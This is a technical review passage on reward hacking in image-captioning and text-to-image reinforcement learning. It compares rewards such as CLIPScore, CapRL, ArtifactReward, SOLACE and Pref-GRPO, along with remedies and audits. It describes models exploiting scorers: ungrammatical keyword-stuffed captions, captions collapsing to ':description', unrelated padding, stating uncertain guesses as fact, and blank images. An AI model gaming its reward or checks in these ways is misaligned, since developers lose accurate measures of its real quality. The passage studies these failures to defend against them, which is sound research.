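Every captioning model scored below people on both precision and recall, with a larger gap on recall. One image shows a broken fire hydrant whose spray makes a rainbow. A model's caption, "A red fire hydrant spraying water on a street", got 5 for precision but 3 for recall because it left out the rainbow. A human caption that mentioned the rainbow got 5 for both. On CIDEr, however, the model's caption scored 205.2 and the human one 120.5. A caption that differed from the model's only in using "spewing" instead of "spraying" scored 139.2.

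The raters were four of the paper's authors, though they didn't know who or what had written each caption. Their agreement was high (a kappa of 0.86 for precision and 0.82 for recall), but the second rater revised the first rater's scores instead of scoring from scratch, so independent raters would probably agree less.

CIDEr correlated with the ratings at 0.21 for precision and 0.11 for recall, while CLIPScore correlated at 0.17 and 0.28. Replacing CIDEr with CLIPScore as a reward should therefore encourage coverage more than accuracy.

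### CLIP similarity as a reward for captions

*Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) tested CLIPScore, the rescaled similarity between image and caption, as a training reward. The captioning model first learned to imitate human captions, then continued with self-critical training on this reward. CLIPScore needs no human captions to score a caption, and it can favour details that human captions leave out.

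The captions became more specific but less grammatical. One description of parked planes ended with "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". CLIP was trained to match captions with images, not to check grammar, so extra words could raise the similarity even if they made the sentence ungrammatical. *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions* had found a similar problem in 2018. Its reward favoured captions that distinguish an image from others, and fluency fell abruptly when that goal was given more weight.

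To correct the grammar, the researchers damaged human captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words. They trained CLIP's text network, with a small added network, to distinguish the damaged captions from the originals. The added network outputs $g(c)$, the probability that caption $c$ is grammatical, and the new reward is

$$R(I,c)=2\cdot\text{CLIPScore}(I,c)+g(c).$$

Training on CLIPScore alone had raised the average CLIPScore by about 0.10, which adds 0.20 to the reward in this formula. A clearly ungrammatical caption can lose up to 1, so writing incoherent captions no longer increases the reward.

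The table compares the rewards. Retrieval is the percentage of captions for which CLIP ranks the right image first. For the last column, five people described the background of each image, and the score is the percentage of their words that the caption includes.

| Training | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Retrieval | Background words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.758 | 110.3 | 21.8 | 11.6 |
| CIDEr | 0.759 | 124.9 | 20.9 | 13.1 |
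| CLIPScore | 0.860 | 11.2 | 42.5 | 20.8 |
| CLIPScore and grammar | 0.793 | 71.0 | 35.8 | 21.8 |

Human captions reached only 29.5% on CLIP retrieval, but CLIP can't independently evaluate captions trained to raise its own scores. The background words are better evidence of added detail because people wrote them. However, they measure only recall, so adding false details doesn't lower a caption's score.

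In a comparison on 50 images, ten people per question chose the better caption. Overall, they preferred the model with the grammar reward to the CIDEr model by 51.0% to 30.8%, and to the imitation-only model by 49.0% to 41.8%. For relations between objects, the grammar-reward and imitation-only models were almost level, at 44.6% to 44.2%. With so few images, this is good evidence that the grammar-reward model improves on the CIDEr model, but weak evidence that it improves on the imitation-only model. The questions asked only which caption was better, so we can't tell whether people chose captions for being more accurate or more detailed.

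### Scoring a caption by the questions it answers

Another way to discourage vague captions is to reward the information that a reader can get from them. *CapWAP* (2020) had a language model search the caption for answers to questions, and the model could report that the caption contained no answer. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to current vision-language models.

TIFA's questions go to a model that receives the image, but CapRL's go to a language model that receives only the caption. Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote multiple-choice questions about each training image. A smaller vision-language model then tried to answer them, and the researchers kept only those that it got right with the image and wrong without it. This left about 75,000 images. During training, the captioning model writes a group of captions for each image and GRPO compares their rewards. If $M$ is the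 text-only model and $a_k$ the correct answer to question $q_k$, the reward is the share of $N$ sampled questions that $M$ answers correctly:

$$R(c)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[M(c,q_k)=a_k\big].$$

"Some cats by a bench" would do badly here if a question asked how many cats there are.

The researchers compared this reward with two others in which a vision-language model judged the caption directly. All three runs started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The table gives the accuracy of a text-only model that answers benchmark questions from the captions. ChartQA uses charts, InfoVQA uses infographics, and the average covers eleven benchmarks.

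| Caption writer | ChartQA | InfoVQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, no reward training | 65.6 | 40.2 | 39.9 |
| UnifiedReward as judge | 54.9 | 33.6 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge | 71.4 | 49.3 | 42.5 |
| CapRL | 80.5 | 64.8 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, no reward training | 80.2 | 60.8 | 48.3 |

With CapRL, the small model matched one with 24 times as many parameters. The model exploited the two judges in opposite ways. With UnifiedReward, its captions kept getting shorter until it wrote only ":description". Xing and colleagues attribute this to the judge's training data, which included many short prompts for image generators. Such captions could hardly have produced the ChartQA score of 54.9, so the tested version probably predates the collapse. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the judge, the model learned to write long passages unrelated to the image.

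The evaluation closely resembles CapRL's reward, since a text-only model from the same family answers the questions in both. A more independent test used the captions to train new vision-language models. On one set of a million images, training with CapRL's captions gave an average score of 58.7 over twelve benchmarks, compared with 56.7 for the set's existing captions. This supports the claim that CapRL's captions are useful, but the existing captions came from another system, so the test doesn't compare the same caption writer before and after training.

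Neither test counts false statements that no question covers, and the reward doesn't penalise them. The multiple-choice format may also encourage guessing. With four options, a text-only model still has a 25% chance of being right when the caption contains nothing relevant. If the captioning model can identify a detail correctly only 40% of the time, stating its guess as fact raises the expected reward for that question from 0.25 to 0.40, even though the guess is usually wrong. CapWAP's option of giving no answer removes lucky guesses when the caption omits the detail, but it doesn't remove the incentive to state uncertain details. Human ratings of precision would show how much this matters, but CapRL's main results are all automated.

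### Captions that grow or shrink

A question-based reward also favours length, because every added sentence may answer another question. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward as hard to hack but adds a term to stop the model from padding its captions to cover more answers. The term is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens and falls steadily to 0 at 3,072. Since 2,048 tokens is roughly 1,500 English words, the term penalises only extreme padding.

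In *BalCapRL* (2026), training without a length control instead made captions shorter than the untrained model's, possibly because short captions avoid invented details. DCScore, a measure of caption quality, fell, but two other measures rose slightly, so a developer relying on those two could have missed the problem. An upper limit on length didn't help, but masking the reward for captions less than half as long as a reference caption largely fixed the problem.

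Other rewards are designed to balance truth and coverage directly. *CCCaption* (2026) combines a reward for completeness with one for correctness. It notes that earlier reinforcement learning had produced wordy captions and severe hallucinations. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) compares the claims in captions, checks the differences against the image, and builds the reward from the results. Its stated aim is to reduce invented details without "conservative under-captioning".

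*Re3Cap* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning only selects the highest-scoring captions from those a model could already write, and it uses image retrieval to prompt the model to revise its captions. If that evidence holds for captioning in general, a reward can change what a model mentions but not what it can recognise. A model that can't count the cats in image A could then increase its reward for truth only by leaving out the number.

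## Ways to make the reward harder to exploit

The simplest way to protect a reward is to add a second scorer. When training with CLIPScore as the only reward produced ungrammatical captions, adding a grammar scorer largely solved the problem. Developers can also change how training uses the scores, or check the results with scorers and people that had no role in training. Each of these methods addresses only some errors.

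### Combining scorers

Combining two scorers makes the reward harder to exploit if they make different errors. Suppose image C, with two cats and lettering that resembles "three", gets 0.95 from a similarity scorer and 0 from a detector that counts cats, for an average of 0.48. Image A, which is correct, gets 0.90 and 1, for an average of 0.95. Image A now ranks above image C, although it ranks lower on similarity alone.

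Averaging two scores doesn't correct errors that both scorers share, which is why combining HPS with Grounding DINO still left malformed objects in the images. Wang and colleagues also combined two scorers, training FLUX.1-dev on the sum of HPSv2 and CLIP scores. The table includes results from UniGenBench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether an image meets each requirement of its prompt. The last two columns come from T2I-CompBench.

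| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.3 | 62.9 | 28.0 | 61.9 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 59.3 | 22.1 | 56.3 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.8 | 64.9 | 26.9 | 61.6 |

Adding CLIP to the reward reversed most of the decline caused by HPSv2, but the generator still scored slightly lower on positions and numbers than it had before reward training. Some images were also still oversaturated. HPSv2 is a version of CLIP with further training, so neither scorer is good at detecting when an object in the prompt, such as a cat, is missing from the image.

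A sum also lets a large gain on one scorer make up for a loss on the other. Using the lower of the two scores prevents this but wrongly fails more correct images. If each scorer independently fails 15% of correct images, 28% of correct images fail at least one.

### A reward for visible defects

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* proposes ArtifactReward to deal with malformed objects. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability of "no", rescaled so that "yes" and "no" add up to 1:

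$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}.$$

The model's weights stay the same, and only the wording of the question changes. The researchers labelled about 200 generated images as having artifacts or not. An automatic procedure then took images that the model misjudged with the current question, identified the mistakes and rewrote the question. It kept the versions that led the model to give the correct labels the highest probability, and repeated the process. The first question asked only about unrealistic artifacts. A later version mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to disregard deliberate artistic styles.

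In the test with 202 pairs of clean and malformed images, ArtifactReward gave the clean image the higher score in 161 pairs, tied in 2 and was wrong in 39. Its accuracy was 0.80, compared with 0.68 for ImageReward, the best of the other scorers. If the test included images that the procedure had used to tune the question, 0.80 overstates its accuracy on new images. Even if 0.80 is correct, a generator could learn to produce the defects that ArtifactReward misses.

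The researchers added ArtifactReward to each of their earlier training runs. The table shows WISE realism scores for the two sizes of Janus-Pro.

| Original reward | 1B, original | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B, original | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
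| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

GPT-4o's realism ratings rose in every run, but agreement from a second automated scorer is weaker evidence than agreement from people.

Consistency improved much less, by at most 0.025 in these eight comparisons. With HPS and ArtifactReward together, the larger generator reached a consistency score of 0.426, still below the 0.434 it had before any training. ArtifactReward therefore made the images more realistic but did not restore the consistency lost during HPS training.

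This is to be expected, because ArtifactReward judges the image without the prompt. Image B may show two perfectly drawn cats, which would leave no visual flaw to lower its score. ArtifactReward could also penalise an image of a five-legged dog even when the prompt asked for five legs.

### Written rules and larger judges

Kao and colleagues tested their weighted list of written rules on MMRB2, a benchmark of human preferences between images. When Qwen3-VL-8B scored each image separately, it ordered 26.5% of pairs correctly without the rules and 62.5% with them. Most of that difference comes from ties. If a tie counts as half a correct answer, the score without rules is 58.0%, so the rules added about 4.5 points.

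Some of the benefit in training came from using written rules at all, not from how the method chose them. AutoRule, an earlier method, also derives rules from explanations of human choices, but without the same selection procedure. The table shows overall scores for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after training. Both sets of rules come from HPSv3's preference data, and Qwen3-VL-8B applies them.

| Reward | TIIF, short prompts | UniGenBench++, short prompts | UniGenBench++, long prompts |
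|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| AutoRule | 69.1 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| AutoRubric-T2I | 71.6 | 62.7 | 66.9 |

AutoRule already achieved most of the improvement over HPSv3 on UniGenBench++, but on TIIF most of the improvement came from choosing better rules. HPSv3 is also a different model from Qwen3-VL-8B, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing the rules down.

HPSv3 predicted human choices on its own test set more accurately than the rules did (74.0% against 63.9%), but it was still the worse reward. Accuracy on a fixed set of preferences is therefore a poor guide to how reliable a scorer will remain during training.

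A rule about the number of objects can't help if the judge miscounts them. Larger judges should make fewer such mistakes. With the rules from HPSv3's data, accuracy on MMRB2 rose from 62.5% with Qwen3-VL-8B to 65.4% with the 32B version and 70.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. But Kao and colleagues used only the 8B model in training, where the judge has to score images at every step. Their results therefore show that larger judges agree better with people, but not whether they are harder to exploit.

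*RewardDance* (2025) also tries to improve the reward by scaling up the reward model. Like VQAScore, it takes its score from the probability of an answer token. The best support for larger reward models comes from Gao and colleagues' language experiments, where larger proxy models led to higher gold scores. Scale doesn't remove every shared error, though, since recent models still tend to give the usual number of parts for an altered image.

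### Using the generator's own confidence

A generator can also supply its own reward. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, call their version SOLACE. It relies on the fact that these generators learn by predicting the noise in a noisy image. The generator first produces an image from the prompt, in the compressed form it works with internally, called a latent. SOLACE then mixes this latent $z_0$ with known random noise $\epsilon$,

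$$z_t=(1-t)\,z_0+t\,\epsilon,$$

and measures how accurately the generator can recover the noise, given the same prompt. If $e_t$ is the mean squared error at noise level $t$, the reward is the average of $-\log(e_t+\delta)$ over several levels, where $\delta$ is a small constant that avoids taking the log of zero. Halving the error adds about 0.69 to the reward.

SOLACE raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.71 and the accuracy of its text on signs from 0.61 to 0.67. The training prompts came from a text-rendering dataset, but the reward used no text reader or detector. In a study with 40 participants and about 3,600 responses, people also preferred the trained generator to the original, both for looks and for how well the images matched the prompt. Many of the other remedies are supported only by automated evaluation. SOLACE also made FLUX.1-dev better at drawing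 text, but its GenEval score stayed at 0.66.

SOLACE can also repair some of the damage from training on an external reward. Training on PickScore had lowered the generator's GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.54. Further training with SOLACE raised it to 0.77, while PickScore fell from 23.50 to 22.73. This can't be only a return to the original model, because the final GenEval score is higher than the original.

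A reward from inside the generator can still be exploited. Noise is easiest to recover from an image with almost no detail, and some runs collapsed into blank or textureless images. This happened when Kim and Cho trained on more than the last 60% of the generation steps or produced the training images without classifier-free guidance. A KL penalty alone did not prevent it. The reward surged during the collapse, so someone had to look at the images to recognize the failure.

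SOLACE is only indirectly related to consistency. The generator receives the prompt when it predicts the noise, so its error should be lower for an image that fits the prompt. But the error covers the whole image, and a missing cat affects only a small part of it. Image B might even score higher than image A if two cats are simpler to draw than three. If the generator has learned that dogs have four legs, a four-legged dog may also score higher than a five-legged one when the prompt asks for five legs.

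Kim and Cho checked prompts with rare combinations and found that CLIPScore hardly changed, but CLIPScore misses many of the errors that matter here. A more direct test would measure AUROC on images that people labelled correct or incorrect. Kim and Cho acknowledge that SOLACE can't target a specific goal by itself, so a developer who wants better counting would still need a reward that checks counts.

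### Rankings instead of scores

The remaining training remedies change how the optimiser uses a reward. GRPO can turn tiny differences between scores into large updates. To avoid this, Pref-GRPO, the method of Wang and colleagues, compares every pair of images in a group and rewards each image by its win rate:

$$w_i=\frac{\text{number of comparisons that image } i \text{ wins}}{G-1},$$

where $G$ is the number of images in the group. GRPO then rescales the win rates in the same way as ordinary scores.

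Wang and colleagues argue that win rates help because they are more spread out than scores. But the rescaling gives every set of rewards the same standard deviation, which removes that difference. In the earlier example of four images with nearly equal scores, the win rates would be 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. These give advantages from −1.34 to 1.34, compared with −1.07 to 1.60 for the raw scores, so the updates are about equally strong.

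Win rates prevent one extreme score from dominating the update. In a group of eight, a single outlier can get an advantage of 2.65, while the winner of a strict ranking gets only 1.53. This should slow the spread of an exploit that gets an unusually high score.

Wang and colleagues' full method uses UnifiedReward-Think, which compares two images directly. They also converted UnifiedReward's ordinary scores into win rates to separate the effect of the rankings from that of the judge.

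| Reward for FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| UnifiedReward, scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| UnifiedReward, scores converted to win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| UnifiedReward-Think, direct comparisons | 69.5 | 70.5 |

Converting the scores to rankings greatly reduced the drift towards dark images, which is good evidence that the rankings themselves make training more stable. But this change accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points that the full method gained on UniGenBench over using UnifiedReward's scores, and the rest came from changing the judge.

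Comparing images in pairs takes extra time. With eight images per prompt, the judge makes 28 comparisons instead of scoring eight images, and the time spent on rewards rose from 3 to 7 seconds per training step. With 16 images, that time rose from 5 to 22 seconds.

Rankings don't correct a judge that is consistently wrong. If lettering in an image makes the judge rank it above the others, that image gets the largest advantage. A strict ranking also has to put one image first even when all of them are correct, so training can still reinforce some images for their style.

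### Slowing or smoothing the updates

GRPO already limits how much one update can change the generator. Let $\rho$ be the ratio between the new and old probability of a generation step, and let $A$ be the image's advantage. Training then maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\eta,\,1+\eta)\,A\big),$$

where clipping keeps the ratio within $\eta$ of 1. Once a step from a high-scoring image has become $1+\eta$ times as probable, making it still more probable brings no further gain in that update.

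*GRPO-Guard* (2025) addresses a flaw in how clipping limits updates to flow-matching generators. The ratios of new to old probabilities tend to be below 1, and their spread differs between generation steps, so the upper limit often fails to stop overconfident updates. The method rescales the ratios so that the limit works as intended. This can delay reward hacking, but it doesn't change which images score highest. With a limit of 20% per round, an exploit could still become about six times as common in ten rounds.

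Smoothing is more useful when an exploit depends on very precise pixel values. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* takes its gradients from a smoothed reward. Suppose a faint pattern raises the score by 0.2, but only if every pixel is almost exactly right. Averaging the score over slightly altered copies of the image removes most of that gain, so the gradient no longer leads towards the pattern. Smoothing does little against an exploit such as the word "three" written in large letters in the image, because the word is still readable in every copy.

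A KL penalty also slows useful changes, so *GARDO* applies it only to images whose reward is uncertain. The generator can then change more freely where the reward seems reliable. This approach can miss errors that don't register as uncertainty. For example, if a developer measured uncertainty by how much several scorers disagree, an image that they all scored too high would escape the penalty.

### Held-out scorers

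Even with these changes, developers still need to check whether the images improved. A held-out scorer, which they use only for evaluation, is a better check than the reward itself. *DreamSync* (2023), an early example, used one question-answering model in training and another in evaluation.

*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses several held-out checks to test Hindsight Twins, a method that trains an image generator on corrections instead of a numerical reward. Suppose the generator draws three monkeys for the prompt "four brown monkeys". A critic, Qwen3-VL-32B, identifies the mistake and writes a longer description of the scene with a gap for the number. Filling the gap with "four" and then with "three" gives two descriptions that differ only in the number. The generator learns from the difference between its predictions for the two.

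The main evaluation used Soft-TIFA with Qwen3-VL-8B, which is from the same model family as the critic. To check for bias shared within that family, the researchers added a second judge, InternVL3.5-38B, and GenEval's detector. The table shows scores before and after training.

| Generator | Soft-TIFA, geometric mean | InternVL3.5-38B | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 33.9 → 45.3 | 50.4 → 59.2 | 73.9 → 77.3 |
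| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 19.6 → 30.7 | 35.4 → 47.9 | 67.3 → 74.1 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 23.5 → 25.4 | 40.9 → 43.9 | 76.4 → 77.5 |

All nine scores rose, so a quirk of the Qwen models alone can't explain the improvement. The gains were smaller on GenEval, whose prompts are easier and leave less room for improvement, but some of the larger gains elsewhere could also reflect errors that the two vision-language models share.

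A held-out scorer can only detect changes it measures. In another experiment, Li and colleagues instructed the critic to add warm sunset light to every description. They then compared Hindsight Twins with an alternative that contrasts the critic's rewritten prompt with a short description of the mistake. The alternative raised the share of the generator's images with sunset light from less than 3% to more than 80%, but its Soft-TIFA score on Qwen-Image-2512 also rose, from 31.8 to 37.6.

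Soft-TIFA was right not to penalise the sunsets, because an image of four brown monkeys at sunset still shows four brown monkeys. But consistency scores alone would not have revealed the serious loss of variety, which the researchers detected by checking specifically for sunset light. Hindsight Twins kept the share of sunset images below 3%, because both of its descriptions had the same lighting, so the lighting had little effect on the difference between them.

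### When two judges make the same mistake

Random errors in the feedback seem to do limited harm, because they push training in different directions and partly cancel out. When Li and colleagues replaced a quarter of the critic's valid comments with comments about other images, the score for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium fell only from 30.9 to 30.4. Replacing half lowered it to 28.4. In the Pref-GRPO experiments, reversing a random 10% of the comparisons lowered the UniGenBench score from 69.5 to 67.9.

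Exploits always push training in the same direction, and a second judge may share them. Many vision-language models learn from similar web images and captions, and some use the same kind of image encoder. They may all report the text on a sign instead of what the image shows, or count four legs on a dog even if the image shows three.

Training against a scorer can make its results misleading. Suppose 60% of a generator's images are correct. Two scorers each accept all of these and 10% of the mismatches, so each accepts 64% of the images overall. Training against the first scorer then changes the mismatches so that this scorer accepts 90% of them. Its acceptance rate rises to 96%, although still only 60% of the images are correct.

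If the second scorer's errors are independent of the first's, its result stays at 64% and reveals the problem. If it accepts 70% of the mismatches that the first scorer wrongly accepts, its result rises to about 85%, and a developer would see a large improvement on both scorers that never happened.

Scorers that work in different ways are more informative than two similar ones. A detector that counts bounding boxes probably won't make the same mistake as a vision-language model that reads lettering. The held-out scorer also has to be kept out of development. If a team repeatedly picks the training run with the best held-out score, it is optimising against that scorer too, even though the score is never used as a reward.

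### New labels from people

People can detect errors that the scorers share, but only if they judge images from the trained generator, because earlier images may not show the exploit. Studies that validate an evaluator need such images too. Wang and colleagues had five people check Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts on 400 cases from UniGenBench. Gemini matched the majority on 83% of them, compared with 92% agreement among the people. The cases came from generators of varying strength, but the study reports no separate figure for the generator trained with Pref-GRPO. It therefore supports using Gemini for general comparisons, but doesn't show that Gemini is equally accurate on images from that generator.

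An audit that compares images from before and after training should mix the two sets and hide which generator made each image. Raters should judge consistency separately from quality.

Labelling only the images on which the training scorer and the held-out scorer disagree saves money and helps find errors that one scorer makes alone, but it can't reveal errors that both make. The sample must also include images that both scorers accept, especially those with the highest rewards. If the developer oversamples either kind of image, they have to reweight the results before estimating the overall pass rate.

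The new labels can also improve the reward. Tuning ArtifactReward's question took only about 200 labelled images, so a team could retune it when new defects appear. But further training against the revised reward changes the images again, so the next audit needs labels for images from the newly trained generator.
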